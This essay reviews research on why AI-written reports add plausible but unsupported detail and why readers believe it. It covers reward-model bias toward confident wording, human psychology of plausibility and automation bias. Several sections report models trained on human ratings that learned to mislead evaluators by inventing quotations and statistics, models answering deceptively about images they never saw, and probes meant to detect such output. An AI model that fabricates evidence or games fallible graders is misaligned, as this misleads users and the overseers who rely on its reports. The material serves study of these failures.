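Developers also train models on people's ratings, and raters have some of the same habits as exam markers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of paid raters to mark specific errors in 900 texts, including news summaries and product descriptions. Another group scored the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other fault. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the request lowered it much less.

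The researchers then varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, as if they knew the topic well. Raters marked the errors again, and the researchers checked about 300 of the texts themselves. The table gives the percentage of texts in which each group found an error, leaving out texts in which the model refused to respond.

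| Tone | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Request misrepresented, raters | Request misrepresented, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, and the raters found the fewest there. The raters' figure for factual errors was more than half the researchers' figure on cautious texts, but less than a tenth of it on assertive ones. The cautious texts may have had fewer errors only because they were shorter and claimed less. The researchers' figures are also rough, because there were only about 60 texts in each of the five styles and the people who checked them had designed the experiment.

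Answers that sounded more assertive also tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match), although good answers may sound assertive because they are good. Raters also preferred longer texts, until they became repetitive. A model trained on such scores is rewarded for sounding sure and saying more, and is penalized little for getting the source wrong.

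Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model does learn from such scores. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on human ratings, which a second model, called a reward model, predicts. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

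People approved the model's answers more often after training, by 6.0 percentage points with a reward model built for this task and by 9.4 points with one built from chatbot users' votes. The share of correct answers barely changed, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. In a programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points and acceptance of faulty programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

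The model also invented evidence before this training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its inventions were more convincing. When it argued for a wrong answer about open-access journals, the trained model made up quotations with figures for the benefit to the British and Australian economies, and an evaluator agreed because of the statistics. The fault lay in what the training rewarded, because when Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

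Raters can't read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so the experiment shows what happens when they can't check everything, which is common in practice. The programming result is less direct, because the training signal came from two simple automatic tests in place of a human rater. The models were also small and from 2023, and both this study and Hosking and colleagues' study are now better read as history than as measurements of current systems.

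### Whether current reward models share the preference

More recent work suggests that reward models still favor confident wording but favor longer answers less consistently. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a public ranking at the time. They took right and wrong answers to the same questions and began some of them with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A sensible scorer would rank a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

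The same study found that an older reward model gave higher scores to long-winded answers to school mathematics problems, but several newer ones penalised them, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long right one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the bias towards length and seem to have overcorrected. Nobody appears to have corrected the bias towards confidence as thoroughly.

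In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a different set of five reward models on pairs of answers in which style favored the worse answer. On one hard set, the reward models chose the better answer 52.5% of the time on average, barely more than chance. On a set of such pairs drawn from chatbot users' votes, the average was about 33%, so these reward models followed style more than the voters did. Both sets consist of difficult cases, so the figures are a poor guide to how the models judge ordinary pairs.

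*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models departed from human judgement both on answers that lacked specificity and on answers full of technical language, so reward models don't simply favour detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes part of the link between length and reward to better content, since a fuller answer is often more useful. Raters can therefore have good reason to prefer detail, but they can't tell a supported detail from an invented one without checking the source.

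These studies concern reward models that anyone can download, and the large AI companies may use better ones. Most of the comparisons are also between answers to questions. None of the studies takes a report, adds an unsupported purpose or occupant, and measures the change in reward. The findings on confident quiz answers plausibly extend to embellished reports, but that's still an inference.

### Questions about images that are not there

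The most direct evidence that models fill in expected content comes from removing the source. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. A faithful answer would point out that there is no chart. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking did so 9% of the time.

OpenAI calls an answer "deceptive" when it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions, for example by implying that the model looked at a chart when it didn't. The company's explanation is similar to the one about exams. Models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their reasoning indicates uncertainty, because they earn a high reward when they succeed.

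The fall from 87% to 9% shows that training can change the habit. OpenAI had given gpt-5-thinking tasks with missing inputs, including missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them, so the test closely resembled the training. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that models should decline, where o3 declined 44% and gpt-5-thinking declined 53%.

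OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) extends the deception checks to more ordinary use. OpenAI took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It uses the results mainly to check for large deteriorations. The card's health tests are more relevant to missing information. GPT-5.4 asked for further context much less often than GPT-5.2 did, and its answers were about 24% longer. OpenAI counts poor context-seeking among the model's main weaknesses. Asking is one honest way to fill a gap, though a model that doesn't ask won't necessarily invent anything.

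Researchers now call answers about absent images "mirages". *MIRAGE* (2026) examined the reasoning that models wrote before giving such answers. The models often relied on clues in the question without mentioning them, and described an image that would lead to their answer. These descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real images. Just naming the dataset that a question came from raised the models' accuracy, which suggests that they had learned what that dataset's questions and answers usually look like.

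A mirage can also occur when the image is present, because a model may answer from the wording and ignore the image. The output alone does not reveal this, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image. The same comparison would be possible for written reports. If a model describes "a young family" whether or not it has the house record, the phrase can't depend much on the record.

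*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces mirages to a gap in training. Ordinary training never shows a model how to respond when an image is missing, so the model responds as if it had worked out the image from the question. The study paired each question with its proper image, a blank image, and a real image of the right kind from another question. Training the model to decline eliminated mirages on blank images, but the model also declined some questions it could have answered. Most of the remaining mirages were on the mismatched images. Reports usually resemble this harder case. For example, a house record may be present and look like the right sort of document, but have no entry on the occupants.

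### Whether the model registers its own uncertainty

A model that embellishes might still have some internal sign that it is guessing, which developers could use to make it hedge. For example, a model asked three times for Kalai's birthday gave three different dates, each worded as if it were certain, so its uncertainty showed only when the answers were compared.

The probabilities that models assign provide similar evidence. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the model was well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers to which it gave a 70% probability were right. After reinforcement learning it was less well calibrated, so later training damaged a usable measure of doubt that pretraining had produced. But choosing among four letters is far simpler than writing a report, where a model can phrase the same claim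 in many ways and its probability is divided among them.

Fein and colleagues found something comparable in reward models when they removed the direction in each model's internal activations that corresponds to hedged wording. Each model then scored plain answers higher on questions where it could tell right answers from wrong ones, and hedged answers higher where it could not. A general preference for confident wording had apparently been masking information about the model's own reliability. Reward models only score text, so models that write reports may differ.

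Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong output with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier research, a similar probe had separated bad output from good almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on models that had become more misleading through ordinary training on ratings. Those models may have had no internal sign of their errors. The probe may also have been trained to detect the wrong thing, since its training examples were answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", which has little to do with doubt about facts.

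Even a perfect measure of a model's doubt would miss some embellishments. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) warn that detectors based on uncertainty often fail when a model is confident and wrong. A model can also be confident and right when it embellishes. In one of their examples, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date that is not in the reference text. The model may have good grounds for confidence because the date appears in other books it was trained on, so its internal state might show no doubt.

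## Why plausible detail persuades readers

If a report gives no sign that an added detail is uncertain, readers have to judge the detail by how plausible it sounds. This is a poor test, because a detail that fits well can make a report more convincing while making it less likely to be entirely true.

### The conjunction rule

Two claims together can't be more probable than one of them alone. This is the conjunction rule:

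P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The claim "someone lives in the house and the back room is a nursery" can't be more probable than "someone lives in the house" alone, however well the two details fit together, because every case in which both are true is also a case in which someone lives in the house.

The effect builds up quickly. Suppose a report contains five additions, each with a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is

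0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If a report contains five added details, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, a reader who accepts all five has a 41% chance of accepting at least one falsehood. With ten such details, that chance rises to 65%.

Additions to a real report are seldom independent. The family and the nursery both come from one guess about a baby, so they tend to be true or false together. If all five additions were always true or false together, the chance that all were true would be 90%. If no two were ever false at once, it would be 50%. In every case, an average of 4.5 of the five are true, which may be good enough for a reader who only wants the gist but is less useful to a housing officer who needs to know whether anyone lives there.

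### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people follow the conjunction rule, under which two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. For their best-known problem, they gave 142 undergraduates a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to judge whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

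Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the statement fit her description better. In another version, students ranked eight statements about Linda by probability, and others ranked the same statements by resemblance. The students' average ranking almost exactly matched the resemblance ranking (a correlation of 0.98).

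Critics have objected that people may not take "probable" in its mathematical sense. The students could also have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions of the question to rule out such readings:

| Task | People | Share who favoured the longer statement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
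| Rate each, with the short one reworded to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose one to bet on, to win $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each, graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

The result of the bet is the hardest to explain away, because the bet doesn't use the word "probable" and a bet on the short statement wins whenever a bet on the long one does. But the rate fell from 85% to 56%, so the wording may account for part of the original result.

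The statistics courses helped only when the two statements were easy to compare. When Tversky and Kahneman put them in the list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the error, about the same as everyone else. The pattern also appeared when separate groups judged the long and short statements. That is closer to how people read a report, because they see the sentence about the young family without a plainer version next to it and have no prompt to notice how much it adds.

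Expert knowledge didn't help either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors short descriptions of patients, such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung after gallbladder surgery, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by likelihood. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such a patient, and shortness of breath is typical. The doctors tended to rank the two together as more likely than partial paralysis alone, and an average of 91% made this error across five such problems. Nearly all of those asked said they had understood that the patient could have other symptoms too. When the researchers showed another group of doctors their mistakes, most were surprised and dismayed.

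None of these experiments used an AI-written report, but an embellishment has much the same structure as the longer statement about Linda. A cot and a sewing machine bring to mind a young family with a nursery more readily than "someone lives in the house". The specific version resembles the record more closely, so a reader who judges by resemblance will find it more believable.

### Ease of reading and repetition

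People also judge claims by how easy they are to process, a quality psychologists call fluency. *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2012) reviews earlier research on this, including a 1993 experiment by Whittlesea. People studied a list of words and then had to say whether a word such as "boat" had been on it. They said yes more often when the word came at the end of "The stormy seas tossed the boat" than at the end of "He saved up his money and bought a boat". The first sentence had led them to expect the word, and they apparently mistook the ease of reading it for a memory.

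That experiment measured familiarity, not belief. Repetition is more directly linked to judgments of truth, because repeated information comes to mind easily and people sometimes mistake this ease for a sign that it is true. Newman and colleagues cite many studies in which repeated exposure to a claim, or simply imagining it, produced illusions of truth over time. Repetition has a longer experimental record than the effect of photographs, which they went on to test.

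Predictable wording and repetition could both plausibly make embellishments more convincing. The words a language model is most likely to write are often the ones a reader expects, so "nursery" reads as smoothly after a mention of a cot as "boat" does after "stormy seas". A long report may also state the same guess in its summary, main text and conclusion, and by the third time the reader may feel they already knew it.

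### Details that prove nothing

A detail can also raise belief in an unrelated claim. Newman and colleagues showed 92 students in New Zealand the names of 80 celebrities, half of them alive, and gave the students three seconds to judge a claim about each. Half of the students judged "This famous person is alive" and the other half "This famous person is dead". Half of the trials included a photograph of the celebrity at work, which didn't show whether the person was still alive.

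The photographs made the students more likely to answer "true", mainly for celebrities they didn't know well. This happened whether the claim was that the celebrity was alive or dead, so the students were not simply treating a picture of a living person as evidence that the person was still alive. A second experiment with 48 Canadian students gave a similar result.

The third experiment is the most relevant to written reports. For half of its 54 participants, the researchers replaced each photograph with a few words about what it showed, such as the person's hair, occupation and a nearby object. For John Key, then prime minister of New Zealand, the words would be "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". These descriptions raised belief about as much as the photographs did. In the fourth experiment, 70 students judged trivia, and a picture of macadamia nuts made people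 more inclined to believe that the nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. The effects ranged from small to fairly large, with the added material accounting for 5% to 19% of the variation in answers not explained by the rest of the design, depending on the experiment.

Newman and colleagues suggest that the extra material helps people imagine the claim, and that people then mistake what they imagined for evidence. If so, the accurate parts of a report can make the embellished parts easier to believe. A reader who has just pictured the sewing machine in the back room, which is in the record, may find it easier to picture the family that the AI added.

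The effect has replicated fairly well. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, report several replications but also found that the effect depends on the context in which people judge the claims. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) shows that it lasts beyond the few seconds of the original task. But Bogart, Loftus and colleagues, in *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, found no increase in "true" answers when they added photographs to a standard test of how misleading information distorts memory. Newman and Garry worked on both the Bogart study and the 2015 replications, so much of this evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Students in all four of the 2012 experiments also had to answer very quickly, whereas people reviewing a report usually have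 more time.

### The witness who remembers everything

A similar problem arises in court. In one experiment, mock jurors read about a robbery and murder in which the prosecution and defence eyewitnesses contradicted each other. The amount of detail in the prosecution witness's testimony affected how credible the jurors found that witness and whether they thought the defendant was guilty. Some jurors reasoned that a witness who gave more detail must have a better memory, both for trivial things and for the culprit. Bell and Loftus (1989) called this "trivial persuasion".

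The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the other two. According to Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell and Jones (1994) ran four studies of how minor details affect judgements of honesty and found no statistically significant effect in any of them. The effect may be limited to certain kinds of case or judgement. The jurors may also be wrong about memory. In a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe, witnesses who correctly identified a culprit remembered the surroundings less accurately than those who did not, perhaps because they had been looking at the culprit's face.

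It is reasonable to give a detailed human account some extra weight. A surveyor who reports a sewing machine in the back room without having entered the house must have invented it, and most surveyors don't invent things, so the detail is some evidence of a visit. The inference is much weaker for a language model, which can write a specific sentence as easily as a vague one, whether or not the record supports it. Readers who judge the model's report as they would a human's will take its detail as evidence that it checked the record.

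### Longer explanations from AI

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether length alone makes people trust an AI's answer. In their two main experiments, 301 participants in the United States saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

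In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The researchers had chosen questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to better answers would have overestimated the models' accuracy on these questions even if the explanations had no effect on them.

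The second experiment avoids this problem because it varied the explanations. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write them at three lengths and with three levels of certainty, and showed them to 179 people. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was correct, even though the answers were no more accurate. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks its answer before writing the explanation, so the explanation's length can't affect whether the answer is right.

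A longer explanation might win trust by looking thorough, without adding any specific detail. The participants also mostly lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, so they had little besides the text to judge by. Many readers of AI-written reports are in the same position, at least when they don't have the source.

### False abstracts in the emergency department

In a 2026 trial, twenty doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each assessed four research abstracts written by GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the other half made deliberately false claims backed by plausible explanations. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes the results, which appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*.

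The doctors said they would act on 31 of the 40 true abstracts they rated and 23 of the 40 false ones, making them 1.35 times as likely to act on a true abstract as on a false one. The confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 1.85, so it just includes 1, the value expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. They gave the true and false abstracts similar scores for accuracy (3.15 and 2.88) and almost identical scores for structure and grammar.

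Yesil concludes that persuasive writing drove the doctors' decisions, because they gave higher scores for accuracy, precision and structure to the abstracts they would act on. But the same doctors gave the scores and made the decisions. A doctor who believed an abstract for some other reason, such as because it agreed with what they already knew, would probably have scored it as accurate too. The trial also had no plainer version of the false abstracts, so it can't separate the effect of the plausible explanations from that of the claims themselves. It collected only 80 ratings from 20 people, and it asked what they would do rather than observing how they treated patients. The trial suggests that specialists can accept fluent falsehoods in their own field, but how often they do so in practice remains unclear.

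### Readers who distrust AI

However, many people rate a text lower once they think an AI wrote it. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of this effect. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted a person or organisation less after learning that they had used AI. In other studies, readers preferred AI-written answers or advertisements when they didn't know the source, but this preference shrank or disappeared once they did.

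Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 readers who knew machine learning to rate three versions of research paper abstracts: the original, one that the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote from the full paper, and one in which the model had edited the original. Some readers were told who had written each version, and the rest had to guess. Those who guessed were confident that they could tell, but they could not do so reliably. Their beliefs about authorship still affected how clear, complete and credible they found the text, and they favoured work they believed was human. The readers rated the abstracts that the model had edited highest, followed by the originals and then those the model had written alone.

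Some readers even treat detail as a warning sign. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students how they spot false AI output. Nearly a fifth of the comments about judging by impression mentioned answers that covered the wrong things, including ones that were too long, too detailed or concerned with trivia. One student was suspicious of "over explaining something simple". But the same category includes answers that were too general, and other students reported that confident, clear answers had misled them.

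General distrust makes readers doubt true details as well as invented ones, and it doesn't tell them which to check. It is also uneven. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found that the format of false medical information changed how credible people thought it was, and that experience with technology did not protect them from believing false AI-generated content.

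Warnings that AI can be wrong may add little for people who are already wary. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students received feedback on their diagnoses that was attributed to ChatGPT. The students gave this feedback much less weight than people usually give advice, and a standard warning about errors made no meaningful difference to their diagnoses.

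Expressing doubt about a particular answer works better. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people were less confident in answers whose explanations began with uncertain wording. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedging every sentence would not have this benefit, because readers could not tell which claims to doubt. Developers also have a reason to avoid hedges, since human raters tend to reward assertive answers.

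### With the source at hand

In most of these experiments, people could not look up the answer. Access to the source should weaken some of the effects more than others for a reader.

When readers can check a report against its source, trivial detail should lose the most influence. Jurors have to judge the witness because they can't see the crime for themselves, but a reviewer with the house record can check whether it mentions a nursery without judging the model's honesty. Photographs and descriptions should also persuade less, since they had little or no effect when the students knew the celebrities. Longer explanations should count for less too. The effect of repetition is harder to predict, because readers may not bother to look up a claim that already feels familiar.

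Having the source at hand may not reduce the error in the Linda problem at all. The students had the whole description of Linda in front of them, and that description made the longer statement attractive. The house record could have the same effect. A reviewer who checks "nursery" against it will find the cot, which makes the nursery more believable. To avoid this, the reviewer has to ask whether the record states that the room is a nursery, not just whether a nursery would fit the record.

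Evidence can also make people more confident than they should be. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared people who fact-checked with retrieved passages, a model's explanation, both, or no help. People who had the passages were more confident than people who had only an explanation, including when their verdict was wrong. With any of these aids, average confidence in wrong verdicts was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people with no help were rightly unsure. Retrieved passages may not contain the answer, so this was harder than checking a report against its complete source.

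Having seen the source earlier protects a reader much less than having it available. In an experiment by Mattea Sim and colleagues, people who had seen an event read a summary of it and then tried to recall a key detail. *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Хусаинов, 2026), a Russian news article on the research, reports that 83.6% got the detail right after an accurate summary, but only 44.8% did after a misleading one. It made no difference whether they thought a person or an AI had written the summary. A doctor who signs a note hours after the consultation may likewise be relying on a memory of the patient that the note has altered.

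## Automation bias and the cost of checking

Access to the source helps only reviewers who consult it, and people consult other evidence less once an automated system has given them an answer. Researchers first studied this form of automation bias in aviation, where pilots can use their instruments to check much of what a cockpit computer displays.

### Errors in the cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which eighty students did a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched several gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. The aid announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told the students who had the aid that it could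 be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events and a wrong prompt on another six. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the events that had no prompt, compared with 3% for students without the aid. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong prompts, although the correct reading was on the screen.

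Psychologists distinguish commission errors, in which someone follows a system's wrong advice, from omission errors, in which someone misses a problem the system did not flag. A reviewer makes a commission error by accepting that the back room of the terraced house is a nursery because the report says so. The reviewer makes an omission error by skipping that sentence because an AI checker that marks doubtful sentences left it unmarked.

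The aid still helped overall. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, gives an average of 89 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 84 without it. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it was right, but the students lost more than half of that gain on the other 12 events.

The students thought that about 82% of the aid's prompts were correct, when 94% were. They followed its mistakes even though they underestimated its accuracy, so blind faith doesn't explain the errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

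In a second experiment, Skitka's group tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's prompts and others that they must, and also taught some about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" next to every prompt. Neither working in pairs, nor the order to check, nor the word "Verify" made a measurable difference. Teaching students about the errors reduced the number of wrong prompts they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not change the number of unannounced events they missed. The second person in each pair also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do, so a partner with no other task might have helped more.

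Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system displayed a false engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to the message, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Reviewers' accounts of how they check reports may be just as unreliable.

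Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, together with work on complacency, or monitoring an automated system too little. They explain both automation bias and complacency partly by where people direct their attention. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete for that attention. Someone who follows wrong advice may not have looked at the contrary evidence, may have looked and discounted it, or may have looked without taking it in. In the last case, a reviewer could honestly say that they had checked the source.

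### Wrong advice to doctors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%. Very experienced radiologists did better but still got fewer than half of those mammograms right.

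A newer experiment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast-imaging reports that ChatGPT wrote and two radiologists checked. Each report came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a sentence interpreting it. Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with an estimate off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each trainee saw only one of them. The trainees then chose the next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

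| Readers | Task | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Rate an image | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Rate an image | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Rate an image | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage trainees (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Choose the next step from a written report | 77.3% | 45.3% |
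| Advanced trainees (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Choose the next step from a written report | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The advanced trainees were hardly affected, perhaps because they could read the findings in a written report. A reader who knows what those findings mean can see that a low risk estimate doesn't fit, whereas a radiologist looking at an image has to find them first. The advanced trainees also reported almost no confidence in the wrong estimates (a median of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the early-stage group). But each group had only ten people, and the wrong estimates were far off.

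Doctors who use a language model to reach a diagnosis face subtler errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

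The doctors given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given sound ones. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages cover all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the reasoning score on the affected cases must have been about 23 points lower.

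None of these three experiments had a group that worked without AI. Diagnostic Imaging notes this limit for the mammography study, and in the trial in Pakistan the comparison group had good advice. The drop in accuracy therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered their accuracy by 40 points, and right ones would have raised it by 20. An experiment shows over-reliance only if people do worse with wrong AI advice than they would without AI.

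Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of such studies, that 12 errors in 40 suggestions is a far higher error rate than systems in clinical use have, and that nobody's health depended on the radiologists' answers. The trial in Pakistan also can't show whether the course on AI helped, because every doctor had taken it. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice did similar harm whether doctors thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be a general habit of taking advice when unsure.

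### What the system did not flag

In an experiment led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, ten mammogram readers interpreted 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool failed to mark 14 cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of these cancers that readers found fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

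Wrong marks did not have the same effect. On 14 healthy cases where the tool marked something suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. Readers could examine a marked area and dismiss it, but when the tool left a cancer unmarked, they had no specific area to examine.

Eye tracking showed that readers also looked slightly less at the cancers the tool had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This change was small compared with the fall in cancers found, so readers may have looked at many of these cancers and judged them harmless because the tool had not marked them. The study was small, and its cases contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening does.

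### Whether it happens with text

Automation bias occurs when people read text. The trial in Pakistan and the experiment with trainee radiologists both used written cases and written advice. Another example, from ordinary practice, is the short interpretation that machines print on a patient's heart tracing. According to *Black Box Warning*, one study found that clinicians accepted a quarter of the interpretations that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

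In all these cases, though, people were diagnosing patients or deciding on their care, not checking a report against its source sentence by sentence. Automation bias could be weaker in that task, because a reviewer of the house report doesn't need a radiologist's skill to see that the record never mentions a nursery. It could also be stronger, because an embellishment fits the record, while a wrong diagnosis often clashes with the patient's symptoms. Tests with planted errors are closer to this task, but they can't isolate automation bias unless they also vary who or what supposedly wrote the text.

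### Why rare errors are missed more often

A reviewer who finds few errors also tends to become worse at finding them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a little like screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people learned to answer "no" quickly, even though the tools were no harder to see.

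Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, explains this with two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a reviewer can tell embellished sentences from sound ones. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the catch rate, which is different.) The response criterion, c, measures how much suspicion the reviewer needs before marking a sentence. Both follow from the catch rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

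d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 0.84. A reviewer with a higher c marks fewer sentences, so they raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer embellishments.

The table shows a hypothetical reviewer who reads 1,000 sentences, 40 of which are embellished. Sensitivity is the same in every row (d′ = 1.68), and only the criterion changes.

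| Criterion | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Embellishments caught | Sound sentences marked | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 80% | 20% | 32 of 40 | 192 of 960 | 200 |
| c = 0.84 | 50% | 4.6% | 20 of 40 | 44 of 960 | 64 |
| c = 1.89 | 15% | 0.3% | 6 of 40 | 3 of 960 | 37 |

If a missed embellishment counts the same as a false alarm, the criterion in the last row gives this reviewer the fewest possible mistakes. To be right as often as possible, the reviewer would mark almost nothing and miss 34 of the 40 embellishments. If half of the sentences were embellished, the criterion in the first row would give the fewest mistakes. It would also be the best choice for the original 1,000 sentences if a missed embellishment were 24 times as bad as a false alarm.

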